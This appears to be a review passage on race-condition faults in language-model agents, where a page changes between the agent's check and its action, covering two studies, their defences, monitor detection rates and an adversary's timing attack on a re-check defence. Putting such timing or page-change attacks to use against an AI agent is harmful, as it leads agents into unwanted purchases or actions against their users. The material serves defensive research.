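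In *Mind the Gap* (2025), Lilienthal and Hong published the first study of the fault in language-model agents. They judged by hand that 56 of 66 tasks in banking, travel, messaging and office work contained a step that relied on an earlier reading still being true. They tried three defences. Rewriting the user's request reduced the number of vulnerable plans only from 55 to 53. An automatic monitor detected 25% of the vulnerable sequences in the reference solutions and 14% in the agent's own plans. Combining two tool calls into one worked much better, because the model no longer had to reason between them.

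With all three defences, the average gap fell from 1.77 to 0.08 seconds. The share of completed runs containing the fault fell from 12% to 8%, a difference of about three tasks. No opponent tried to use the gap, so these figures measure exposure.

In *Atomicity for Agents*, Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested ten open-source agents that operate a web browser. In one task, the agent was supposed to buy a ticket only if it cost $600 or less. The page showed $500 while the agent was deciding and $700 by the time it clicked. In other tasks, an advertisement moved to where a button had been, or a one-time password expired.

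All ten agents failed on at least one kind of change. Three withstood layout changes because they select a button by name instead of by its position on the screen, so they don't click whatever has moved there. That did not help with the ticket, where the correct button was still in place but its meaning had changed.

*The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents*, a survey published in July 2026, lists only these two studies in its category for this fault.

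### Reading again just before acting

Jiang and colleagues' defence records changes to the page while the agent plans, and checks the record just before the agent acts. If anything relevant has changed, it cancels the action and alerts the user. They added the defence to one agent and ran 14 test cases ten times each. Every case produced the fault at least once without the defence, and none did with it. Adding a warning about page changes to the agent's instructions made no difference. The check took less than 0.05 seconds per action.

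This is the only defence in these studies that its designers tested against an opponent who tried to get around it. A gap of about 0.13 seconds remains between the check and the action, and a change during it goes unnoticed. The opponent knew that planning took roughly 10 to 15 seconds but not when it would end. If planning is equally likely to end at any moment in that range, a single change falls within the gap at most 0.13/5, or 2.6%, of the time. The opponent tried two timing strategies 1,000 times each, and succeeded twice with one and three times with the other.

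A rate of 0.3% is low for one visit, but over 1,000 visits it gives a 95% chance of at least one success. The low rate also depends on the opponent being unable to tell when the agent is about to act.

The defence could keep the agent from finishing its task, because each relevant change to a page can cancel an action, and many pages change constantly for harmless reasons, such as a new advertisement. Jiang and colleagues counted how often the fault occurred but not how often the protected agent finished its task. An opponent who only wants to block the agent could do so by changing the page repeatedly.

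The gap closes completely only if the check and the action become one step. Jiang and colleagues propose that browsers accept an action together with a condition, and carry it out only if the condition still holds. The order for the ticket would then include the $600 limit, so the agent would not need to know whether the price had changed. A car cannot do this because the road can change before it acts, so it has to keep enough distance to stop for whatever may have changed since its last reading.
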